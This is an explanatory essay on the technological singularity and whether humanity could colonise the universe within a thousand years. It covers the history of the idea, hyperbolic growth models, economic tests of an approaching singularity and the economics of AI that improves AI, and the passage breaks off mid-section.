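# The technological singularity and whether humans could colonise the universe within a thousand years

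## What do the two claims say, and who has made them?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances so fast that it changes human life in ways people beforehand could not foresee. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and most versions since 1965 depend on machines that can outthink people. People often add a second claim, that this kind of technology would let humanity spread to other stars, across the Galaxy and eventually through the universe, perhaps within a thousand years. The two claims are separate, because technology could advance this quickly without anyone settling space, and a persistent civilisation could reach the stars through slow progress.

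### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" came into the discussion through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the Hungarian-American mathematician who had died in 1957. Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam was summarising the conversation, so it is unclear from his sentence which of them chose the word, but later writers have often quoted the sentence as von Neumann's own.

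In mathematics, "essential singularity" is a technical term. The function 1/x grows without limit as x approaches zero, but a function near an essential singularity follows no trend, because in any neighbourhood of the point it comes as close as you like to every possible value. Nobody can now say whether either man meant the phrase so exactly, but it fits a breakdown of prediction better than it fits a steeply rising curve. Just before this passage, Ulam records another worry of von Neumann's, that humanity's interests might change and its present scientific curiosity might cease.

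Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism in 1965. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought such a machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the twentieth century.

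Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularised the word "singularity". In a 1983 article for the magazine *Omni*, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Part of his reasoning came from writing fiction, since a novelist cannot write a convincing character who is cleverer than any human without being able to think that character's thoughts.

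Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, turned the idea into a forecast with dates. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he defined the singularity as technological change "so rapid and so profound that it represents a rupture" in human history, and he based the forecast on a long record of exponential growth in computing. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level artificial intelligence (AI) in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

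These forecasts have a mixed record. The twentieth century ended without the machine Good had predicted. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, predicted in 1988 that the computing power for human-level AI would exist before 2010, and ten years later he expected human-level AI by 2040. The end of Vinge's window and the first of Kurzweil's dates are both still a few years away.

### Three meanings of one word

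These authors meant different things by "the singularity." Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2007 that the usual definitions conflict with one another. It helps to distinguish three of them.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean accelerating change. On his account, technology improves exponentially, meaning that it multiplies by a constant factor in each unit of time, and he thinks the factor itself is rising. He says that growth rates stay finite, that there is no discontinuity, and that the change is a rupture only from the point of view of people who cannot keep up. His singularity is therefore a period of very rapid growth with no particular point that deserves the name, unlike a finite-time singularity, where the curve reaches infinity at a definite date.

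Vinge, and perhaps Ulam, used "singularity" to mean a horizon beyond which people cannot predict events, because nobody can work out in advance what minds greater than ours will decide once they are making the decisions. In this sense, the failure of foresight matters more than the speed of change. Kurzweil disagrees. He grants that human brains are limited but holds that humans can still make "meaningful statements about the nature of life after the Singularity", and he makes many himself.

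In Good's sense, the singularity is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, each round faster than the last. It could begin even if technology in general had not been accelerating, and it could stall if each improvement made the next one harder to find.

The differences matter for anyone who argues from the singularity to interstellar colonisation. Someone who holds the accelerating-change view can extend a curve and read off a date for interstellar travel, though the date is only as reliable as the curve. On the horizon view, nobody can foresee what happens after the singularity, including whether the minds that exist then will colonise anything, so Vinge's premise undercuts the colonisation forecasts that people base on it. Good's intelligence explosion offers a reason to expect much better spacecraft designs, but the spacecraft would still have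 to be built and travel the distance.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and described the transition as part of "one crazy exponential", with no decisive tipping point. This description fits Kurzweil's sense of the term, not Vinge's. In Good's sense, the announcement would be a checkable claim about how AI research now works. Elon Musk said the same month that the singularity had arrived, and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said it began in 2026. Such announcements are hard to assess until the speaker says which of the three things has begun.

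### The claim about the stars

The most literal version of the colonisation claim is a book by Marshall Savage, *The Millennial Project*, which came out in 1992 with an introduction by Arthur C. Clarke and the subtitle *Colonizing the Galaxy in Eight Easy Steps*. Savage gives each step a name, mostly from myth:

1. Foundation: an organisation to gather the people and the money.
2. Aquarius: floating cities on tropical seas, which draw power from the difference in temperature between surface and deep water.
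3. Bifrost: a launch system that drives craft up a mountain on an electromagnetic track and then pushes them into orbit with lasers.
4. Asgard: large habitats in Earth orbit.
5. Avallon: domed craters on the Moon.
6. Elysium: a Mars made habitable.
7. Solaria: a cloud of habitats around the Sun that uses much of its light.
8. Galactia: the stars.

Savage's plan relies on patience, solar energy and compound growth rather than a singularity. Each step is supposed to produce the surplus needed for the next, and this dependence is the plan's greatest weakness. Even if each of the eight steps had a generous four-in-five chance of success given the one before, the chance of completing them all would be about 17 per cent. The sea cities show how difficult a single step can be. With surface water at 25°C and deep water at 5°C, a heat engine running between them can be at most about 7 per cent efficient,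 and pumping up the cold water uses some of the energy it produces. Ocean thermal power does work, but it is a poor source of the surplus that the later steps need. More than thirty years on, nobody has built the floating cities. Even the last of the "easy" steps would colonise only one galaxy, which is far less than the universe.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil describes a last epoch of history in which intelligence that began on Earth spreads outward and saturates the matter and energy of the universe. He says that how long this takes depends on whether the speed of light is an immutable limit, a condition that people who repeat the claim tend to omit. He suggests that there may be subtle exceptions to the limit, and that a sufficiently advanced civilisation would find and use them. The fast version of his forecast therefore depends on physics that nobody has discovered. If there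 are no exceptions, he still expects intelligence to fill the universe, but no faster than light can travel.

Kurzweil also has an unusual view of who the colonists would be. He expects most intelligence to be non-biological by the end of this century, yet he insists that it "will continue to represent the human civilization". On that view, humanity reaches another star when a machine does, even if no living person is aboard. Many readers will be reluctant to accept this, and much of the disagreement about colonisation is over whether such an arrival counts.

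A third and better-known source for the thousand-year figure is the physicist Stephen Hawking, though he did not forecast colonisation. He told the *Daily Telegraph* in 2001 that he did not think humanity would survive the next thousand years unless it spread into space, because too many accidents can befall life on one planet. In 2016, answering questions around his Reith Lectures for the BBC, he said that the yearly chance of a disaster on Earth may be low, but that it adds up to near certainty over the next thousand or ten thousand years. Hawking was setting a deadline by which people ought to be living elsewhere as insurance against such a disaster. That is not evidence that they can, and a few self-sufficient settlements would meet the deadline. It was not very firm either, since by 2017 he was speaking of a hundred years.

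### Distances and energies

Light travels at about 300,000 km a second, a speed physicists write as *c*. A light-year is the distance light covers in a year, roughly 9.5 trillion km. Astronomers also use the parsec, which equals 3.26 light-years.

| | Distance |
|---|---|
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 light-seconds |
| Sun to Neptune, the outermost planet | about 4 light-hours |
| Sun to Proxima Centauri, the nearest other star | 4.2 light-years |
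| Width of the Galaxy's disc of stars | about 100,000 light-years |
| To Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy | about 2.5 million light-years |
| To the edge of the observable universe | about 46 billion light-years |

People have travelled only as far as the top line. The Galaxy, or Milky Way, holds between 100 and 400 billion stars. The observable universe is everything whose light has had time to reach us. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but the edge of the observable universe is much more than 13.8 billion light-years away because space kept expanding while the light travelled. This expansion also carries distant galaxies away from us, so a ship leaving now could never reach most of them, even at the speed of light. The smaller region it could still reach is the reachable universe, and "colonise the universe" can sensibly refer only to that.

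The other measure is energy. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilisations into three types by how much power they could use. Type I used the energy available to humanity at that time, Type II the output of a star, and Type III the output of a galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) explains that he wanted to work out what sort of civilisation could send information between the stars. UC San Diego's *Lesson 9*, an astronomy course page, gives his figures for Types I and II in ergs per second, which convert to 4 trillion watts and 4 × 10²⁶ watts.

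On Kardashev's own definition, then, humanity has been a Type I civilisation for sixty years. Later writers raised the bar to all the energy available on a planet, and the astronomer Carl Sagan turned the three types into a continuous scale:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts, so Type I is at 10¹⁶ watts, Type II at 10²⁶ and Type III at 10³⁶. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, the logarithm of which is 13.3, so K is 0.73.

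Because the scale is logarithmic, humanity, at 0.73, would still need about 500 times its present power to reach Type I, and about 20 trillion times to match the whole output of the Sun. The scale also doesn't measure how far a civilisation has spread. One could capture all of its star's light without leaving its home system, and another could settle a dozen nearby systems using a modest amount of power.

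### Hassabis and Musk

Two of the most powerful people in the AI industry now make both claims together. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In a 2025 interview with *Wired* he said that if all went well with artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across the board), the result should be an age of human flourishing "where we travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", and added, "I think that will begin to happen in 2030." In the headline of Burleigh (2025), *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*, this became a prediction that we will colonise the galaxy in 2030, but Hassabis said only that it would begin then, and only if all went well. It is unclear what he expects to begin in 2030. The most natural reading is that the age of flourishing begins then and the travel comes later.

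Hassabis's later remarks fit that reading. In a February 2026 podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), he expected a new golden era of discovery in ten or fifteen years, after which new materials and energy sources would eventually allow people to explore the galaxy. At a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) event, he guessed that in ten years people would look back and see that they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". He does not explain in any of these remarks how people would reach another star. His expertise is relevant to the AI half of the forecast, and the rest is hope about what AI might discover.

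Musk is pursuing his aims through SpaceX, the rocket company he controls, which merged with his AI company xAI in February 2026. Announcing the merger, he described the mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" (Fortune, 2026). A few days earlier, on 30 January, SpaceX had asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to put up to a million data-centre satellites into orbits between 500 and 2,000 km high. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". GeekWire reported that the same sentence in the application also referred to humanity's "multiplanetary future amongst the stars".

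SpaceX used the same language with investors. The mission statement in its May filing for a stock-market listing, printed in Fortune (2026), includes the aim "to extend the light of consciousness to the stars". Robert Bryce, who writes on energy, counted three mentions of the Kardashev scale in the 308-page filing, including a forecast that a "perpetually expanding spacefaring civilization" would bring humanity to Type II. The website of Terafab, the chip factory that Musk's companies are building in Texas, gives a Type III goal: "We aspire to be a galactic civilization". It is unclear whether "we" means humans, since Musk has also called humanity a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence.

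The FCC approved SpaceX's million satellites on 25 November 2026, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had petitioned against the plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026); the filing lists collisions, failed disposal and casualties among the concerns. SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive its usual deployment deadlines, but the order sets four, which IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) lists: a first working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full million by 2040. SpaceX loses the authorisation if it misses them. Its Starlink network has just over 11,000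 satellites in space, so the plan calls for about ninety times as many.

Even complete success would be a very small first step towards Type II. Terafab's site mentions a terawatt (10¹² watts) or more of solar power. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a terawatt is about one part in 380 trillion of what a Type II civilisation would use. Adding it to humanity's present consumption would raise K by 0.002. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) notes that Tesla's lawyers have defended Musk's exaggerations in court as "corporate puffery", but also that his companies carry out most of the world's recent launches into orbit. The satellites are an engineering project that may or may not work, while the galactic civilisation mentioned on the same page is a slogan.

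### What "within a millennium" can mean

None of these people makes the whole claim as it circulates. The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Good, and the idea of filling the universe comes from Kurzweil, subject to his condition about the speed of light. The thousand years comes from Hawking, who was talking about survival. Hassabis and Musk speak of the Galaxy and set no thousand-year date. The combined claim, "humanity could colonise the universe within a millennium" (by about the year 3026), can mean at least four things.

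The colonisation claim can mean that within a thousand years humanity will have the machines, energy and knowledge to begin colonising the universe, whether or not anyone has begun. This reading is closest to what enthusiasts for the singularity usually argue, since it concerns only technology.

Colonising the universe within a thousand years can mean that humanity launches probes to every reachable galaxy in that time, even if they arrive later. The probes would have to be self-replicating, building copies of themselves from material at their destination, because nobody could send a separate ship to every star.

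A more modest reading requires only a first settlement at another star. Of the four readings, this is the only one Hawking's argument needs. It is also the one where it matters most whether the settlers are living people or machines, since a probe could count as a launch but hardly as an inhabitant.

The claim can also be read literally, to mean that by 3026 the last ship will have arrived and humanity will have settled every reachable galaxy.

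## Does the record of growth point to a singularity?

Human population and economic output grew faster and faster for thousands of years, and extending that acceleration far enough gives a date when the numbers become infinite. Several people have calculated such a date, and one of their results was 13 November 2026, when the world held about 8.3 billion people. Only some accelerating curves reach infinity at a finite date, which matters when judging how much weight these forecasts deserve.

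### Which curves reach infinity

For exponential growth, if y is the quantity and a its constant growth rate, then

dy/dt = a·y, which gives y = y₀·e^(at)

At a constant growth rate a, the doubling time is always 0.69/a, so an economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles every 23 years. It becomes very large but never infinite.

In double-exponential growth the growth rate itself rises exponentially:

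growth rate = a·e^(ct), which gives y = y₀·exp[(a/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]

This soon outruns any ordinary exponential, but whatever date you put in for t, the answer is still a finite number.

Hyperbolic growth is different because the growth rate depends on the size of the thing that is growing:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B) with B above zero, which gives y = [s·B·(t* − t)]^(−1/B)

As t approaches the date t*, the bracket shrinks to zero and y goes to infinity. Of the three curves, only this one has a finite-time singularity.

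Suppose a population takes 100 years to double, then 50 years to double again, then 25, and so on. Infinitely many doublings happen within 200 years, since 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 100/(1 − ½) = 200. This is the hyperbola with B equal to 1. Now suppose the nth doubling takes 100/n years, so the first five take about 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20 years. These times also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, and it takes about 12,000 doublings to fill a thousand years. This series is close to a double exponential. The two series have the same first two doubling times and differ by about eight years on the third, so a historian with rough figures for the early part could not tell which one the population was following.

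### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technological, supplies the tools for the next, so progress speeds up. Success also attracts more resources, which increases the acceleration itself and makes growth doubly exponential. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, as he expected the shrinking of transistors to do by 2019, and then a new one takes over. He expects the machine intelligence created in 2045, his date for the singularity, to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. Growth would still be finite then, because a double exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date.

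Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted how much computing speed a thousand dollars would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They ranged from mechanical devices through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. The speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote in 2001. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014.

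Kurzweil's argument becomes weaker when he extends it from computing to progress in general. He claims that the world will make about 20,000 years' worth of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the rate of around the year 2000. He assumes that this rate doubles every decade. If each decade is credited with the rate it reaches at its end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. Neither figure means much without a definition of what is doubling. In computing it is calculations per second per dollar, but for progress in general Kurzweil uses the frequency of "paradigm shifts", such as fire, the wheel and the World Wide Web, and he decides what counts as one.

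Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had compiled a list of such milestones that Kurzweil went on to use, objected on two grounds. People pick the milestones by hand, and they naturally see more of them in the recent past, which they know best. His other objection was that an S-curve fits the same milestones about as well. The usual S-curve, the logistic, multiplies exponential growth by a factor that falls as the quantity nears a ceiling M:

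dy/dt = a·y·(1 − y/M)

The number of fruit flies in a milk bottle follows a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the population still grows 99 per cent as fast as it would without one, so early data give almost no evidence of whether there is a ceiling or where it is.

Kurzweil can accept that single technologies follow S-curves, because under his law of accelerating returns a new curve begins when the old one flattens. In computing that had happened four times by 2001, which is decent evidence about computing but poor evidence about everything else. Airliners became much faster until the jets of the 1960s, and today's fly no faster. Anyone who argues from the law to starships has to explain why spacecraft will improve as computers have and not as airliners did.

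### The day world population was to become infinite

A hyperbolic forecast gives a specific date, so it can be proved wrong when that date passes. The best-known example is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that creatures who can talk to one another might do the opposite. People form coalitions and pool what they know, until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. More people would then mean faster growth. They collected 24 independent estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and the best fit was

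N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the time to the next doubling is always about half the time left, as in the series of 100, 50 and 25 years. (The paper prints 0.445 of the time left, which doesn't agree with its own formula.) The curve missed the estimates by only about 7 per cent on average. By the authors' reckoning, Charlemagne could have used the method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

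The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke. It was a Friday the thirteenth and, according to UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), a profile from the university's alumni association, von Foerster's birthday. The authors also ran the formula backwards, which put the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Their serious purpose was to argue for birth control, and they proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would keep families to a little over two children. They mention that someone had suggested space travel as an alternative, and regret that the emigrants could have no re-entry permit.

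Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the forecast curve in 1994, half-way to the predicted date. But growth had already slowed by then. David Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and then fell by half. On the 1960 curve, growth should have been 3 per cent in 1994 and 14 per cent in 2020. Population should have reached today's 8.3 billion in 2004 and 179 billion a year before the predicted date.

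The growth rate fell because people chose to have fewer children as their countries grew richer, not because of famine or crowding. Demographers call this change the demographic transition. The technical paper behind Roodman's essay, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), gives United Nations figures of 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s and 2.47 in 2015–20. The world came close to the family size that von Foerster and his colleagues wanted without anyone building a peoplo-stat. Their formula could not account for this change because it contained only the number of people and the date. It had described two thousand years of population growth quite well, but the growth rate began to fall eight years after they published.

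### Ten thousand years of output

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola a better foundation. In his model, people use technology, A, to produce food from a fixed amount of land. Population, N, grows until there is only enough food for subsistence, so better technology supports more people without making anyone richer. Each person has the same small chance of having a useful idea, which everyone can copy, so the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to N. Because N rises with A, the percentage growth rate of N is also proportional to N, which is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1. Kremer fitted a growth equation to population estimates from a million years ago to 1960 and got a B of 1.22.

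He also had evidence that doesn't depend on extending a curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans arrived. The regions' progress did follow their size, and the people of Flinders Island, the smallest, had died out. Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in many ways besides population. Still, the result supports the mechanism, at least for the world before 1500.

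Small changes to the growth mechanism can remove the singularity. Ronald Lee, the demographer whose model Kremer adapted, had made growth depend on the logarithms of population and technology. Roodman points out that this produces double-exponential growth, which has no singularity.

Robin Hanson, another economist, rejected the smooth curve in 2000 and described history as a sequence of exponential "growth modes". The economy doubled roughly every 230,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth became about 250 times faster at the first transition and about 60 times faster at the second. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, though Hanson himself suggested a figure in days. A finite number of exponential modes would never make the economy infinitely large. The forecast also rests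 on only two earlier jumps, which are weak evidence for the size of a third and weaker evidence for its date.

David Roodman, who worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), made the most careful attempt to fit the whole record. He began with ordinary growth theory, in which output comes from labour, equipment, skills and technology. In Robert Solow's textbook model, technology improves at a steady rate for reasons outside the model, and this keeps growth steady. Roodman assumed that output is also invested in technology. If an economy starts with one unit of each input and an output of 1, a generation that doubles its labour, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling its technology as well doubles output again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it can triple every input, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Solow had once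 mocked results of this kind, saying that it is one thing to claim a quantity will eventually pass any bound and another to claim it will pass any stated bound "before Christmas".

Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with random shocks to represent plagues, wars and inventions. He ran it thousands of times. In one run output exploded before 3000 BCE, and in others it had not done so by 5000 CE. When he started the model from the real economy of 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that output would never become infinite was about one in 10⁶⁹. That probability assumes the model is right and doesn't account for the chance that it is wrong.

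Roodman provides the best evidence against his own curve. He fitted the model to the data up to each date and checked whether the next figure fell in the expected range. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, so the industrial revolution was more of a break than a smooth hyperbola allows. The four latest figures, all since 1990, were lower than the model predicted. On the simple fitted line, the doubling of world output that ended in 2019 should have taken about 13 years, but it took 19. Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. He takes the infinity in the model as a sign that the system is unstable and could shoot upward or collapse. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a crash.

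The first two points in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart, and his figure for world output in 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion, is a guess of 4 million people multiplied by an assumed $400 a head. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so for nearly all of the period his output figures are population estimates multiplied by an assumed income, and his fit is less independent of the earlier population work than it looks. The historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many researchers use, admitted that they had sometimes, though not often, pulled numbers out of the sky. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued in 2020 that figures this poor cannot distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a few separate jumps. I think that objection succeeds against any particular date for a singularity. It is weaker against the claim that growth has accelerated, because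 no plausible correction to the ancient figures would have foragers doubling their numbers every 19 years for long.

### Looking for a singularity in the national accounts

If a singularity were approaching, ordinary economic statistics should change first, and Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, worked out which ones. He points out that "the economy does not run on bits alone". However cheap computing becomes, production also needs labour, energy and materials, so the outcome depends on how easily information can replace them, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, the scarce inputs remain a bottleneck and cheaper computing eventually stops mattering. If it is above 1, computers and software take over more and more of production. Growth then accelerates, because an economy can produce computers but cannot produce workers in the same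 way.

In one simulation, Nordhaus held labour constant, let capital improve by 10 per cent a year and set the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 1.25. Growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages soared, although labour's share of income fell towards zero. In the limit, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, so output follows a double exponential and does not become infinite at any finite date. Nordhaus dates the singularity to when the economy grows by 20 per cent a year.

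He ran six tests on American data:

| What an approaching singularity should bring | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Close to 1, on either side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
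| The capital stock outgrows output | The ratio has slowly fallen since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital takes a rising share of all capital | Rising | Positive, but over 100 years away |
| Unmeasured gains from computing show up in other industries | No broad rise | Negative |

Another test, of consumer spending, was also negative. Across 89 spending categories since 1929, the ones whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of budgets, which slows growth a little. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and still thought so when the paper appeared in a journal in 2021.

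Two of these results are weaker than they look. The hundred-year figures come from extending slow trends in a straight line, which is a bad way to date a singularity because its main feature is accelerating growth. The capital-output test may also point in the wrong direction. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a project that updates Nordhaus's work every month, omits the test because each unit of capital should eventually produce more in a heavily automated economy, which would lower the ratio of capital to output.

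The Stanford researchers follow twelve indicators and compare each with the range expected from its history up to 2019. In the update of 1 July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, and both continue trends that began long before the current AI systems. Real interest rates had moved from neutral to mild since an earlier edition. Growth in output and growth in productivity, which a singularity is supposed to raise, were both neutral. The researchers see "no decisive evidence" of a transformation.

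Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, is more hopeful about productivity than that summary suggests. Fortune (2026) reports his estimate that American output per hour rose about 2.7 per cent in 2025, against an average of 1.4 per cent over the past decade. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* disputes that technology explains the rise. It cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that excludes the effect of working existing people and machines harder. That measure grew by 0.07 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. One year of either measure is too noisy to settle the matter. But even if Brynjolfsson is right, 2.7 per cent is close to the average American rate between 1947 and 1973, so it would not by itself point to a singularity.

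Investors are betting on something larger. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter note that the five biggest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend about twice that in 2026. They calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. The spending reflects what the firms expect, or what they fear missing, and such expectations can be wrong, as those of many railway investors were in the 1840s.

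### More researchers for every idea

In Kremer's model, more people have more ideas and growth speeds up, but this has held less well over the past half-century. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) splits growth into the number of researchers and the growth that each one produces. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier draft, puts the fall in research productivity in semiconductors at 6.8 per cent a year, which halves it about every ten years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues also found declines in the other industries, products and firms they examined.

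Whether research has become "harder" depends on what you count. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that after 25 doublings a chip is some 32 million times as dense as it was, so the latest doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first and unsurprisingly takes more people. That is a fair objection to the title, but it doesn't support the case for a singularity, which requires percentage growth to rise. In chips, 18 times the effort produced the same percentage growth as before. The steady trend that Kurzweil extends into the future has depended on a growing research workforce and would have slowed without one.

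Falling research productivity does not by itself rule out an explosion, because the number of researchers could grow faster than the problems get harder. In Roodman's model, an exponent measures how much existing technology helps or hinders the next advance, and growth is still explosive unless that exponent falls below about −9. The American figures that Bloom and colleagues use imply roughly −3. But the model also assumes that every input, including population, grows as output does, and population stopped doing so with the demographic transition. Richer countries can move more of their people into research, and poorer countries can educate more of theirs, but neither shift can continue indefinitely if the total population stops growing.

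A 2021 report by Tom Davidson for Coefficient Giving explains both the long acceleration of growth and the steady century that followed by how extra output was used. Until about 1880, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas, so growth accelerated. After that, extra output went into higher living standards instead of larger families, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. On this account, there is no reason to expect growth to accelerate again while the workers are human. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, though, more output could again pay for more researchers, and adding one would take as long as building a computer instead of the twenty years it takes to raise a person. We cannot learn from economic history whether such systems will be good enough, or how quickly new ideas would become harder for them to find,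 because no past economy had workers of this kind.

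## Could AI that improves AI make progress explode?

AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate by itself, or they could speed it up once and then run into harder problems. The outcome depends on whether better AI adds research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find. Some estimates from past research suggest it would, and others suggest it would not. A rough calculation from September 2026 suggests that the feedback from better AI to faster research is too weak to sustain acceleration, though it is getting stronger.

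### From Good to Chalmers

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because even if each machine designs the next, each improvement could be smaller than the last or slower to arrive.

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, filled in the steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010):

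1. Within centuries, people will build AI as intelligent as they are.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Within further decades there will be superintelligence, which he placed as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

Each step holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines.

The second step depends on whether people can extend the method that produces the first human-level AI to make more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, for example, but parents cannot extend that method to produce greater intelligence. Chalmers expected AI to come from a method that people can extend, and so far the training of large neural networks has been one.

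The third step needs the stronger premise that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose instead that the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better still, with the gain halving each time. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Chalmers thought his premise plausible, but it is a claim about how research works, which philosophy alone cannot settle.

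His timescales are long enough that he would still be right if superintelligence took four hundred years to arrive. That would leave six hundred years of the millennium to use it.

### When each round is faster than the last

Economists have turned Chalmers's premise into a quantity they can try to measure. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard equation from the economics of innovation. Leaving out a constant, it is

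growth rate of A = E^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of software, roughly how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power ("compute"), and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra effort, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves. This second effect is behind the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found.

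While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). This is the hyperbola that von Foerster fitted to population, with λ − β in place of B. Progress accelerates only if λ exceeds β, and slows down if β is larger, even though AI is still improving AI.

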